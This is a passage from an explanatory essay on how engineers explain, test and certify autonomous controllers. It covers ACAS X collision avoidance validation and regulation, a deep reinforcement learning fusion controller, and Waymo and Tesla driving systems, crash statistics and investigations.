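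Defenders of explicit models answered that structure helps even in large systems. Game engines and epidemic simulators are too big for any one person to understand completely, yet engineers can extend and repair them part by part. Sceptics doubted that this would be true of models learned from data, since people wrote the engines and simulators by hand and chose every name in them.

Most planners that work today are closer to the hand-written programs. The ACAS X table is enormous, but it follows from a model with five variables and a few penalties, and engineers can read that model instead of the table. An end-to-end network usually has no such short description. However, reading the model did not let the designers of ACAS X foresee the dangerous advice that Jeannin and colleagues found in the table. Explicit structure makes a fault easier to locate and correct, but it helps people much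 less in anticipating the fault.

### Why this action, what would change it, and what comes next

Engineers can explain a planner's choice of action by citing its belief and action values, which they know produced the choice. If the belief came from a perception model, this explanation doesn't cover how that model produced its output. For a network, engineers can trace every multiplication, but to describe the computation in ordinary terms they have to rely on probes, maps or fitted rules, which may be incomplete or wrong.

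Engineers can learn what would have changed a planner's decision by changing a number and rerunning the planner. The car with one decision to make would have crossed if its belief in an ambulance had been below 0.1. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024) describes a way to answer a user who thinks the planner should have acted differently. The method compares the expected results of the user's alternative with those of the planner's policy, feature by feature. The paper demonstrates it on two search-and-rescue cases. For the car, the features could be the waiting time and the chance of meeting an ambulance.

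Mazzi and colleagues caution that such questions are very difficult to answer for online planners like POMCP, because the necessary information may not be available while the planner is running. POMCP runs few simulations of actions that look poor, so its estimates for the rejected alternative may be unreliable. If engineers have saved the belief, they can run more simulations from it later.

Engineers can run the same kind of experiment on a network, often faster, because they can change the input and rerun the network in a fraction of a second. For a camera-based controller, they need a realistic altered image, and the result shows that the change affected the output but not how the network used it.

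The hardest thing to learn by inspecting a controller is what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. A fitted rule describes only the runs it was fitted to, and a planner's action values are only as good as its model. The model does help engineers decide what to test. If it has no state for a pedestrian the tracker has missed, they can see the omission and stage that situation. For the CoinRun policy, the corresponding clue was the coin's fixed position in the training levels. An engineer who had only the network's weights would have had no obvious reason to test the policy with the coin moved.

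## What deployed aircraft and road-vehicle systems show

Inspecting a controller shows little about how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions, so regulators also want evidence from tests and actual use. ACAS X has passed a long approval process, but in mid-2026 no airline was using the version made for airliners. By then, road vehicles that rely heavily on trained networks had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

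### Why the evidence for ACAS X comes from simulation

Airliners collide too rarely for airlines to learn from experience whether a new system is safer. Katz and colleagues put the rate for passenger and cargo jets at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so a collision happens roughly once every nine years. If a new system prevented a fifth of these collisions, it would take many centuries to distinguish the improvement from chance.

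Developers therefore use an encounter model, which statistically generates realistic situations in which two aircraft come close. For the US model, researchers collected nine months of radar tracks from most of the continental United States and picked out the close encounters. They fitted two Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each variable depends on the others. For example, aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster. The first network draws the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and the second moves the aircraft forward in time.

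Developers spent 15 months alternately running such simulations and adjusting the ACAS X logic. They also flew 279 scripted encounters in two series of test flights, partly to check that the simulations were accurate. Ordinary airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months. According to Katz and colleagues, the airline trial led to changes in the tracking software and in the logic for traffic alerts, which prompt pilots to look for another aircraft but not to manoeuvre.

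### Objections from European testers

European organisations ran their own tests. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note*, from the European Union's air-traffic research programme, summarises the results up to 2019. If every airliner switched from TCAS to ACAS Xa, safety in European airspace would improve by 16 per cent, and advisories would fall by 90 per cent when one aircraft levels off 1,000 feet above or below another, which is common and harmless.

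The testers also listed several concerns and sent them to the FAA:

- ACAS Xa gave no corrective advisory in about twice as many very close encounters as TCAS.
- It sometimes reversed its advice three times in one encounter, which pilots would find stressful and might not obey.
- It issued more complicated sequences of advice, so its benefits depended more on pilots following that advice faithfully.
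- Above 13,500 feet, the risk from aircraft without a collision-avoidance system was about 1 per cent higher than with TCAS.

Some of Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs about simplified systems related to ACAS X had also failed because of repeated reversals. The same weakness therefore appeared independently in the proofs and the simulations.

The tracking software in ACAS Xa was overconfident, meaning that it gave the collision-avoidance logic too small a region for the intruder's likely position. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that this did not affect the whole system, because the developers had tuned the logic to allow for the tracker's actual accuracy. That is a sensible solution, but it means that the belief in ACAS Xa is not quite the probability distribution that POMDP theory assumes. Because the logic is tuned to one tracker, engineers who improve the tracker may also have to retune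 the logic.

The specification changed in the following years. The notice *ED-256 Ch. 1 MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2019) from EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, announced fixes for problems found in the first implementations, along with changes that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had requested. A draft revision from EUROCAE (2022) combined these with changes that manufacturers and the developers of other ACAS X versions had proposed.

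### The comparison with TCAS

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) contains the evidence prepared for EASA's decision. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, adapted the US encounter model using more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data. Some of the recorded pilots had been obeying TCAS, so their tracks already reflected its benefits. The researchers removed the effect of TCAS where the data showed that it had issued an advisory. They then ran TCAS and a revised ACAS Xa through the same encounters, equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

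| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety when pilots follow their advisories | 16 to 24% better with ACAS Xa |
| Safety when one pilot does not | about 47% better with ACAS Xa |
| Number of advisories | about 60% lower with ACAS Xa |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | 85% with ACAS Xa, 97% with TCAS |
| Encounters with less than 5 seconds between the traffic alert and the advisory | 104 with ACAS Xa, 71 with TCAS |

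Several concerns from 2019 remained. ACAS Xa still issued no advisory in more of the very close encounters than TCAS did, though only where the aircraft were converging very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no harm from this. It also caused more large departures from the planned altitude. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was more effective when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system, but this difference was at most a tenth of the overall benefit. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa, monitoring it in service, and warning pilots in training that some very close encounters would produce no advisory.

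The safety gain is modest because TCAS already removes most of the risk. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS makes a mid-air collision about 62 times less likely if both aircraft carry it and both pilots follow its advisories. Cutting the remaining risk by a fifth would raise that factor to about 78. Reducing unnecessary advisories may matter more, since pilots often ignore advisories. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports FAA figures showing that 65 per cent of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70 per cent with advisories to descend.

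EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) proposed allowing ACAS Xa in European airspace on a voluntary basis. A European Union regulation (2025) now lets larger aeroplanes carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS. In a draft of the regulation, EASA described ACAS Xa as the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to TCAS in that airspace. Equivalence is a much weaker claim than the guarantees researchers attribute to planners. The European validation compared ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulated traffic, but did not examine how far the ACAS Xa policy was from optimal or whether it could ever allow a collision.

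### Approved, but not yet in airliners

ACAS X is a standard example of a planner in real use, but The Air Current reported in early 2026 that the FAA had not yet certified any commercial version. The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa equipment took effect in February 2020. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation by an FAA official, said that nobody had yet applied for certification under it. Some accounts say ACAS X is already flying, and Bianco's 2026 column, *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, states that it has been operational on commercial aircraft for years, but these sources are less well placed to know.

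AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that European regulators have approved ACAS Xa but that nobody has deployed it. A product manager at ACSS, which makes TCAS equipment, told AIN that US rules will require it only on entirely new types of aircraft. He expected it to enter service between 2035 and 2040 if no new law was passed. ACSS planned to certify the ACAS X version for large uncrewed aircraft in 2027 and the one for helicopters around 2029.

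Katz and colleagues describe manufacturers looking up values in a table that comes with the ACAS X standard. Researchers have built neural networks that compress this table, but that description does not support Bianco's further claim that modern implementations use them. Regulators have therefore approved a table computed from a model, which sets no direct precedent for approving a trained network.

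ACAS Xa has no service record, so nobody can yet compare its simulated benefits with operational experience. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, when the system enters service, investigators will need software that displays the quantities it used in its decision at each second of an encounter, as well as training in how it decides.

### The collision near Washington

A simple rule can override any collision-avoidance logic. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that the airliner's TCAS gave the crew a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision. It issued no instructions to manoeuvre because it suppresses them below 900 feet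 when descending and below 1,100 feet when climbing. Its designers chose these limits to avoid nuisance alerts near airports, and the system worked as intended.

In a simulation of the accident, ACAS Xa gave its traffic alert eight seconds earlier than TCAS did. Like TCAS, it would not have instructed the pilots to manoeuvre, because it has the same altitude limits. According to The Air Current, the designers kept those limits so that crews could move easily between the two systems. When investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in simulation, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 per cent. The limit is a rule outside the optimisation, so optimising the planner's table more accurately would not have changed the outcome. Engineers can find such a rule by reading the specification, and they knew about this one, but regulators reconsidered it only after an accident.

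The NTSB has since recommended that new and existing airliners carry ACAS X. In November 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash* (Funk, 2026) reported an agreement to require civilian aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. ACAS X needs ADS-B In, so the requirement would remove one obstacle to its introduction.

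### What aviation regulators ask of a trained network

The FAA classes a missing or incorrect advisory from ACAS Xa as a hazardous failure. According to Maggard, software that could cause such a failure without warning must meet Level B of DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. A lookup table fits this standard fairly well because the program that reads it is ordinary code and the table is fixed data that manufacturers can check for corruption.

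EASA asks for additional evidence when a component is trained by machine learning. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary of EASA's concept paper, developers must follow a "W-shaped" process, which adds stages for training and verifying the model to the usual sequence of design and testing. They cannot rely on statistical tests alone. They must state how well the model's performance will carry over to new data, check the model against a formal specification, and show that it is stable in all the conditions it is meant for, including rare ones.

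A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, a US-based standards organisation, is preparing AS6983, a standard for learned components that Christensen and colleagues still described as forthcoming in 2026. Researchers have worked out how a safety net, which combines a network with stored exceptions, could meet the standard's objectives. They treat the planner's table as the specification, so a combined system that always gives the table's advice meets every requirement in the table. This argument does not apply to a network that learned by trial and error, because such a network has no table to serve as its specification.

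Christensen and colleagues report that developers have made learned components compatible with conventional assurance only up to Level C, and only in selected applications. Their main example is a network that classifies runway signs. ACAS Xa needs Level B, for which they consider the standard methods insufficient. EASA's 2024 guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not yet reinforcement learning. Katz and colleagues describe deep reinforcement learning alternatives to the ACAS X table as "often brittle". No deep reinforcement learning controller appears to have met the assurance demands for a function as critical as collision avoidance.

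### Deep reinforcement learning in a fusion experiment

Deep reinforcement learning has controlled machines that are hard to control, in settings where a failure was unlikely to hurt anyone. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) used it on a fusion device in Lausanne that holds a very hot gas, called a plasma, in place with magnetic fields. A network trained entirely in a simulator read the device's magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second, and it held the plasma in several shapes.

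The researchers took several precautions. A conventional controller created the plasma, and the network took over only once the plasma was stable. During training, the simulator ended a run if the plasma or the coils went beyond set limits, and the reward steered the network away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly. Each experiment lasted only a few seconds. The result shows that a policy can transfer from a good simulator to a fast and unstable physical system. However, the network's inputs were a modest number of magnetic measurements, so the experiment provides little evidence about control from camera images.

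### Where learning enters in road vehicles

Waymo and Tesla both rely on trained networks but structure their systems differently. Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Their trained driving model identifies objects explicitly, and a separate layer checks its trajectories. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras. The release notes for version 12, which reached customers in 2024, describe a single end-to-end network for city streets. The network was trained on millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

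Learning from video clips of driving is mainly imitation, which Rowe and colleagues identified as the dominant method for end-to-end driving. Reinforcement learning usually supplements it. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving, combining imitation with rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In the most dangerous test scenarios, this policy failed 38 per cent less often than one trained only by imitation. Human drivers rarely get into such situations, so recordings of their driving contain few examples to imitate.

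Neither company's public descriptions mention a POMDP planner. The road vehicles known to have used one are research prototypes, such as the golf cart that DESPOT drove among pedestrians. The main fielded systems therefore lie between the two approaches. They do not keep the kind of explicit belief that a POMDP planner searches from, and they did not learn to drive from camera images by trial and error alone.

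Deployed road vehicles show that networks can turn high-resolution camera images into driving decisions fast enough for real traffic, which no belief-based planner has done with images of that size. But Full Self-Driving customers have to watch the road and take over when necessary, and Waymo's driverless taxis do not depend on cameras alone.

### What crash rates can and cannot settle

The most careful comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo's own staff. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025 with human driving on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's vehicles had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96 per cent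 fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

These differences are too large to dismiss, although Waymo has an interest in the result when it evaluates its own product, and human crash records are less complete than Waymo's. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so 200 million miles of average human driving would involve only two or three deaths.

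Tesla's figures are much less informative. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.4 million miles when its Autopilot driver-assistance technology was in use and one per million miles when it was not. Drivers use such systems disproportionately on motorways, where crashes are rarer for everyone, and a person was supervising throughout, so the Autopilot figure reflects the driver and the road as well as the car.

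Waymo's and Tesla's systems differ in sensors, maps, routes and supervision as well as in their method of control, so Waymo's lower crash rate does not show that its way of dividing up the driving task is safer than Tesla's end-to-end network. Separating these effects would require running different controllers in the same vehicles on the same routes, which neither company has reported doing.

### Investigations into road vehicles

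Crash investigations give more detail about how controllers fail. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The car used separate software for perception, prediction and planning. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructed the car's decisions from recorded data. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. The software also didn't account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. When it detected the danger, it delayed braking for a second to guard against false alarms.

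Investigators could make this diagnosis because the software produced explicit intermediate results, which let them read the label and predicted path at each moment. But nobody at Uber had foreseen how these design choices would combine. The software also didn't maintain a belief. A planner that kept probabilities for "pedestrian", "bicycle" and "vehicle" need not have discarded its record of the woman's movements whenever the most likely label changed.

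In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after more than 50 reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving into oncoming lanes. In the same month it began investigating Waymo, whose taxis had passed school buses that were stopped for children. Waymo changed its software, but the Austin school district reported further violations, and in December Waymo issued a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles. Waymo's system represents objects explicitly and has a separate checking layer, but these features did not make the fault easy to foresee or to fix at the first attempt.

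NHTSA learned of these faults from reports about vehicles already on public roads. Under US law at the time, manufacturers certified their own vehicles, and no federal standard set a level of performance that driving software had to reach before they deployed it. ACAS Xa, by contrast, had to match its predecessor over the equivalent of 30 billion simulated flight hours before European regulators would let airlines install it.
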